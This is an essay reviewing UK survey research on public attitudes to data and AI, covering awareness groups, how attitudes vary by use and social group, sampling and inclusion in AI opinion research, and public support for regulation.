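The sample divides into four groups by awareness and four by attitude. The "Aware" (25%) got most answers right, "Believers" (38%) tended to call statements true, "Disbelievers" (14%) tended to call them false, and "Don't knows" (23%) mostly said they didn't know. Among the attitude groups, the "Critical" (36%) felt strongly that they wanted more control and disliked companies profiting from personal data. The "Cautious" (34%) leaned the same way but less strongly, the "Neutral" (13%) mostly took no side, and the "Agree" group (17%) agreed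 with nearly everything. The table shows how each awareness group splits across the attitude groups. Its "Cautious" figures for the Aware and the Disbelievers are the remainders after subtracting the other three attitude groups.

| | Critical | Cautious | Neutral | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 46% | 31% | 9% | 14% |
| Believers | 37% | 33% | 9% | 22% |
| Disbelievers | 20% | 34% | 21% | 25% |
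| Don't knows | 34% | 41% | 19% | 7% |
| Everyone | 36% | 34% | 13% | 17% |

The Aware are the most critical group, at 46%, compared with 36% of everyone and 20% of Disbelievers. This is the opposite of what we would expect if knowledge led to approval. Taylor and colleagues conclude that organisations need to improve what they do with data, because explaining it better won't remove people's concerns. They still favour transparency, since people want to know who has their data.

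The pattern is less simple than the main result suggests. The Critical and the Cautious together made up 77% of the Aware and 75% of the Don't knows, so people who could answer very little were almost as likely to have misgivings, though milder ones. Among the Disbelievers the share was only 54%, and nearly half were in the Neutral or Agree groups, compared with 30% of everyone. But there were only about 280 Disbelievers, and some may have ticked the same box each time, which would make them look both unaware and uncritical.

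The survey has other limits. Its respondents had opted in to paid online surveys and were slightly better qualified than the population. No statistical test clearly favoured four groups, so another team could reasonably have picked a different number and got different percentages. The researchers also told everyone the correct answers before asking for opinions, so the groups differed in what they had known beforehand, but all had seen the same answers by the time they gave their views.

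A single survey cannot show whether learning about data makes people critical or whether critical people read more about data. The team could have partly tested this by showing a random half of the sample the correct answers before the opinion questions and the other half afterwards.

The Ada Lovelace Institute had already rejected the deficit model in its 2022 evidence paper, which said that raising awareness of data's benefits would not increase trust by itself. But the same paper cites a literature review by Administrative Data Research UK that found several studies in which people became more accepting after they learned how laws and oversight protected the data. Both can be true because it matters what people learn. Learning that a shop tracks its customers, for example, is different from learning that the law stops it from selling the data.

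For *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 about eight uses of AI. They calculated a "net benefit" score by subtracting each person's level of concern about a use from the benefit that person saw in it. They then estimated how age, income, awareness and other factors each affected the score when the rest stayed the same. For six of the eight uses, people who had heard of the use were more positive about it. The exceptions were police facial recognition and large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

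This is nearly the opposite of what Taylor and colleagues found, although having heard of something is a much weaker test than answering 19 questions about it. People who have heard that AI can read cancer scans may have heard mainly good news. In the same analysis, graduates were more sceptical than other people about most uses, which fits the Sheffield result better. Together, these studies undermine the idea that knowledge reliably leads to approval, without establishing that it reliably leads to criticism.

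AI researchers still seem to believe in the deficit model. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Communications of the ACM about a University College London survey in which researchers attributed the public's lack of trust to "low AI literacy".

### Attitudes still depend on the use

The 2025 survey strongly supports the review's claim about context. The share of people who saw a benefit ranged from 91% for police facial recognition to 36% for mental health chatbots. It was 86% for assessing cancer risk from a scan and 47% for deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits. LLMs had a net benefit score of 0.38 and mental health chatbots scored −0.56, even though LLMs may power these chatbots. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that respondents may not have realised this.

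People also saw good and bad in the same use of AI, as the 2020 review suggests they would. Most approved of AI in cancer detection, but 64% worried that medical staff would rely on it too much instead of their own judgement.

Researchers not involved in the Sheffield project have reached similar conclusions. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies published between 2011 and 2025, covering uses from healthcare and education to self-driving vehicles. They found that individual, contextual and technical factors repeatedly influence what people think, and that attitudes vary from one field to another. They were likely to notice differences between fields because they set out to compare them, but they reviewed more than twice as many studies as Kennedy's team, on a different subject.

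The British government now starts from the same premise. In the third wave of its regular survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation describes public opinion as "greatly nuanced and context dependent".

### The evidence on inequality is mixed

In the 2020 survey, social groups differed more in what they knew than in how they felt. Only 16% of Asian and 19% of Black respondents were in the Aware group, compared with 26% of white British respondents, but similar shares were Critical (35%, 38% and 35%). Among LGBTQ+ people, 34% were Aware, compared with 23% of heterosexual people, but 36% of each group were Critical. Disabled and non-disabled people barely differed on either measure.

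Age made the most difference to attitudes. Among people aged 18 to 24, 27% were Critical, compared with 44% of those aged 55 to 64. The youngest were also the most likely to be Disbelievers, at 26% against 9% of people over 55. (The article's discussion section has this the wrong way round.)

Taylor and colleagues take the similarities to mean that people outside disadvantaged groups also worry about how data uses affect those groups. This differs from the review's conclusion that inequality shapes what people feel. Their study also can't settle the question of poverty, because its breakdown covers gender, ethnicity, education, age, disability and sexuality but not income.

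The 2025 survey does cover income, and supports the review better. Its researchers deliberately included large numbers of people on low incomes (1,319) and people with few digital skills (962), as well as 433 Asian and 198 Black respondents. People on low incomes had lower net benefit scores for most uses of AI, even when the researchers held education, age, ethnicity and digital skills constant. Police facial recognition concerned 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people, compared with 39% of the public. Using AI to decide who gets welfare benefits concerned 71% of Black people, compared with 59% of the public.

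These groups weren't more negative about everything, though. Eighty per cent of both Black and Asian people saw a benefit in LLMs, compared with 63% of the public. With other factors held constant, Asian people were more positive than others about most uses, and Black people's lower scores were no longer statistically significant. In *How do people feel about AI?*, a talk about the survey, Modhvadia says people from low-income backgrounds were more concerned about every technology the survey covered. But in the survey report, 42% of them were concerned about LLMs, compared with 47% of the public.

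Findings on digital exclusion show the same inconsistency. In the fourth wave of the government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, digitally disengaged people were more concerned than the online population about data security and the impact of AI. But in the 2025 survey, people with few digital skills were less concerned than average about LLMs (38% against 47%) and mental health chatbots (55% against 63%). Perhaps people worry about AI in general but have no strong view of a chatbot they have never used. The Ada Lovelace Institute also thinks its sample probably included too few people with low digital skills.

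The later surveys support the claim that social position affects attitudes, but not a general rule that disadvantaged people are more worried. How data or AI is used usually affects attitudes more than which group a person belongs to. In the 2025 survey, the share of people who saw a benefit was 55 percentage points higher for the use rated most beneficial than for the one rated least beneficial, while people on low incomes were seven points less likely than the public to see a benefit in robotic care assistants.

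Social groups also agree on some policies. In a King's College London poll covered in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, more than half of every group supported both guaranteed retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI and a tax on the companies that replace them.

### Whom researchers ask about AI, and how

Kennedy and her co-authors also complained that researchers neglect inequality and that researchers' methods affect their results. Co-author Susan Oman later examined whether the same was true of research on AI, in an evidence review for the 2024–25 project Public Voices in AI. Kennedy was also on the project's team, so Oman's review is more a continuation of the 2020 review than an independent check on it.

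The conference abstract *Public voices in AI* sets out the plan to extend an analysis framework similar to the one from 2020. The reviewers would look at each study's questions, sample, recruitment, funding and motives, add new criteria for equity and inclusion, and again combine database searches with snowballing. Oman (2025), in *Assuring Inclusive AI*, explains why she didn't want a standard systematic review. Reviewers who do these prefer large representative samples and randomised trials, and often exclude small participatory studies in obscure journals, which may be the only studies that include marginalised people. The disadvantage of keeping those studies is that reviewers have to decide for themselves how far to trust each one.

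In February 2025, Oman and Cannizzaro put the total at around 350 pieces of evidence in *Re-viewing evidence as call to action*. Oman gave the total as 320 when presenting the findings in Parliament that March.

Oman and her colleague Sara Cannizzaro had expected researchers to lead with public concern more often than they did. Some reported awareness neutrally or stressed that opinion was split, and others emphasised support for AI. Few went as far as the researchers behind a 2022 survey of 15,000 Europeans, who wrote that most "were not concerned with AI at all". Oman and Cannizzaro's finding is about how researchers present their results, so it doesn't contradict the 2020 review's finding that concern is widespread. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that concern had risen since 2022/23 for all six uses it had asked about before. For welfare decisions, it rose from 44% to 59%, although the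 two samples were not fully comparable.

Oman argues in *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people’s experiences and opinions* that researchers who are positive about AI tend to find that the public is positive too, while critics of AI tend to find that the public is worried. She takes this to show that researchers' motives and methods affect their results.

They probably do, but researchers also choose what to study. An enthusiast for medical AI may ask about cancer scans, which most people like, and a critic may ask about welfare decisions, which fewer do. Both would then report public opinion accurately. Separating the two explanations would require comparing enthusiasts and critics who had asked about the same use. GovAI's *What Does the Public Think About AI?* introduces a database of more than 200 survey studies from 2014 to 2023, which would be a good place to start.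 Oman is a critic herself, so by her own reasoning readers should allow for that.

Oman is more persuasive on sampling. Her main example of what she calls "inclusion washing" is a study that reported Black women's support for AI in breast cancer diagnosis. The researchers spoke only to Black women and worded their questions in a way that made this result easy to get. Other researchers add minority respondents to a sample but never analyse their answers separately, or don't check that people with different languages or disabilities can understand the questions. Oman gives examples of these faults but doesn't count them, so it is hard to say how common they are. Her own team did something similar when it recruited extra Universal Credit claimants in 2020 and then published its main article without separate results for them.

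Even researchers who try to include enough people from minority ethnic groups can fall short. The Ada Lovelace Institute considered nine survey providers for its 2025 survey and wanted at least 380 people from each such group it studied. The panel it chose had only 353 Black members. The researchers invited all of them, and 198 took part. The Institute also acknowledges that a category as broad as "Asian" hides differences between, for example, Bangladeshi and Chinese people. More money would help, but someone would first have to recruit better panels.

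Some later pollsters have made similar efforts. In December 2025, Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass* surveyed 2,911 UK adults, with extra samples of 250 Black British and 250 South-East Asian people. Stone's *UK AI Compass Report* uses the results to divide the public into six "mindsets", much as Taylor and colleagues divided theirs into groups.

Oman has since begun collecting examples of public participation. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) announces a case book of more than 80 participatory projects on AI, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries, and presents it as a direct response to her evidence review. Those totals show that large-scale participation is possible, but not whether the people AI affects most took part.

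### The demand for regulation

The Ada Lovelace Institute made the most direct use of the 2020 review in policy work. In a 2022 paper for officials rethinking Britain's data laws, it cited the review as its first piece of evidence that the public wants more and better regulation. According to the institute, Kennedy and colleagues had concluded that existing research suggests regulation is "a requirement for fairer data practices".

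This gives regulation more prominence than the review did, since Kennedy and her co-authors listed it alongside honesty, dialogue, redress and personal control. The Institute next cites two Doteveryone surveys. The review had also drawn on Doteveryone's work, so an official who counted each item separately would count some of the evidence twice.

Later surveys nevertheless found similar support for regulation. In the 2025 survey, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier, and 65% said the same of procedures for appealing against its decisions. NatCen, the research centre which supplied the sample from its panel, reports that support for such laws is similar across political orientations. Questions that mention no drawbacks can overstate support for regulation, but in the King's College London poll two-thirds wanted close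 regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development.

People agree less about who should ensure that AI is used safely. When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked, 58% chose an independent regulator and 58% chose the companies that develop AI. People under 45 were more likely to choose the companies, and people over 55 were more likely to choose the regulator.
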